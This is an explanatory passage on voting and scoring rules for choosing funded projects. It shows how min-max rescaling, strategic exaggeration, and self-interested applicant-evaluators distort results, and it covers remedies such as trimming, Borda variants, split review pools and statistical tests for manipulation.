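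They lose it if evaluators score projects relative to each other. Suppose the group uses min-max scaling, with 10 for each evaluator's best project and 0 for the worst. With only A and B, their means are 6.67 and 3.33. With all four projects, A still has 6.67, but B rises to 7.33 and wins, because B is no longer the worst project for evaluators 1 and 2 and its score from each goes from 0 to 6. Evaluators may also rescale their own scores this way when they judge a proposal against the others.

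A group can reduce the problem by limiting each team to one proposal and merging near-duplicates before anyone ranks them. It needs to set the rules for this in advance, or the power to manipulate the result passes from the applicants to whoever merges the proposals.

### Limiting one evaluator's influence

Fixed limits on scores are the simplest protection for the mean-score rule, but evaluators may still be tempted to give only the highest or lowest scores. If everyone in a large group does this, the mean-score rule becomes yes-or-no voting, which selected much worse portfolios in the innovation simulation.

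Trimming gives stronger protection against a single manipulator. With three evaluators, it leaves only the middle score. In the first example, the middle scores stay at 8 for A and 7 for B when evaluator 3 exaggerates, so A still wins. The protection is weaker when the honest evaluators disagree, and it fails if two of the three work together.

Groups can trim Borda points too. After evaluator 3 buries A, A's points are 3, 3 and 0 and B's are 2, 2 and 3, so A still has the higher middle value. Mattei and Perny studied a broader family of rules that weight each score by its place among the project's scores. In their experiments, some of these rules were less open to manipulation than the Borda rule. Groups can also award points only for the top half of each ranking. This often did better than the full Borda count in Ianovski and colleagues' simulations.

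### Evaluators who are also applicants

Barring people from judging their own projects is an obvious precaution, but they can still mark down their closest rivals. The ban can also distort mean scores. Suppose two applicants agree that the first one's project is better. The first gives the two projects 9 and 8, and the second, who is harsher, gives them 6 and 5. When their scores for their own projects are removed, the better project has a 6 and the other has an 8.

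A stricter approach is to prevent applicants' reports from affecting the chances of their own projects. The organisers can divide the applicants into two halves, have each half judge only the other's projects, and fund a set number from each. But if eight of the ten best projects are in one half and each half gets five places, three of those eight won't be funded. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) points out that protection from manipulation isn't enough by itself, since a procedure that gives out fixed, arbitrary evaluations can't be manipulated either. Dividing applicants also doesn't stop them from helping friends in the other half, and Olckers and Walsh report that such favouritism is common.

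Organisers can also reward careful rankings, as in Merrifield and Saari's telescope scheme, or look for signs of cheating. Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test that checks whether evaluators' rankings help their own entries more than chance would explain. When the researchers gave the test the correct rankings, it detected the students' manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials in the four rounds against honest competitors. Without the correct rankings, it detected the manipulation in at most 17%. A group choosing projects doesn't have the correct rankings, so it would need a second set of rankings from people with no project in the competition.
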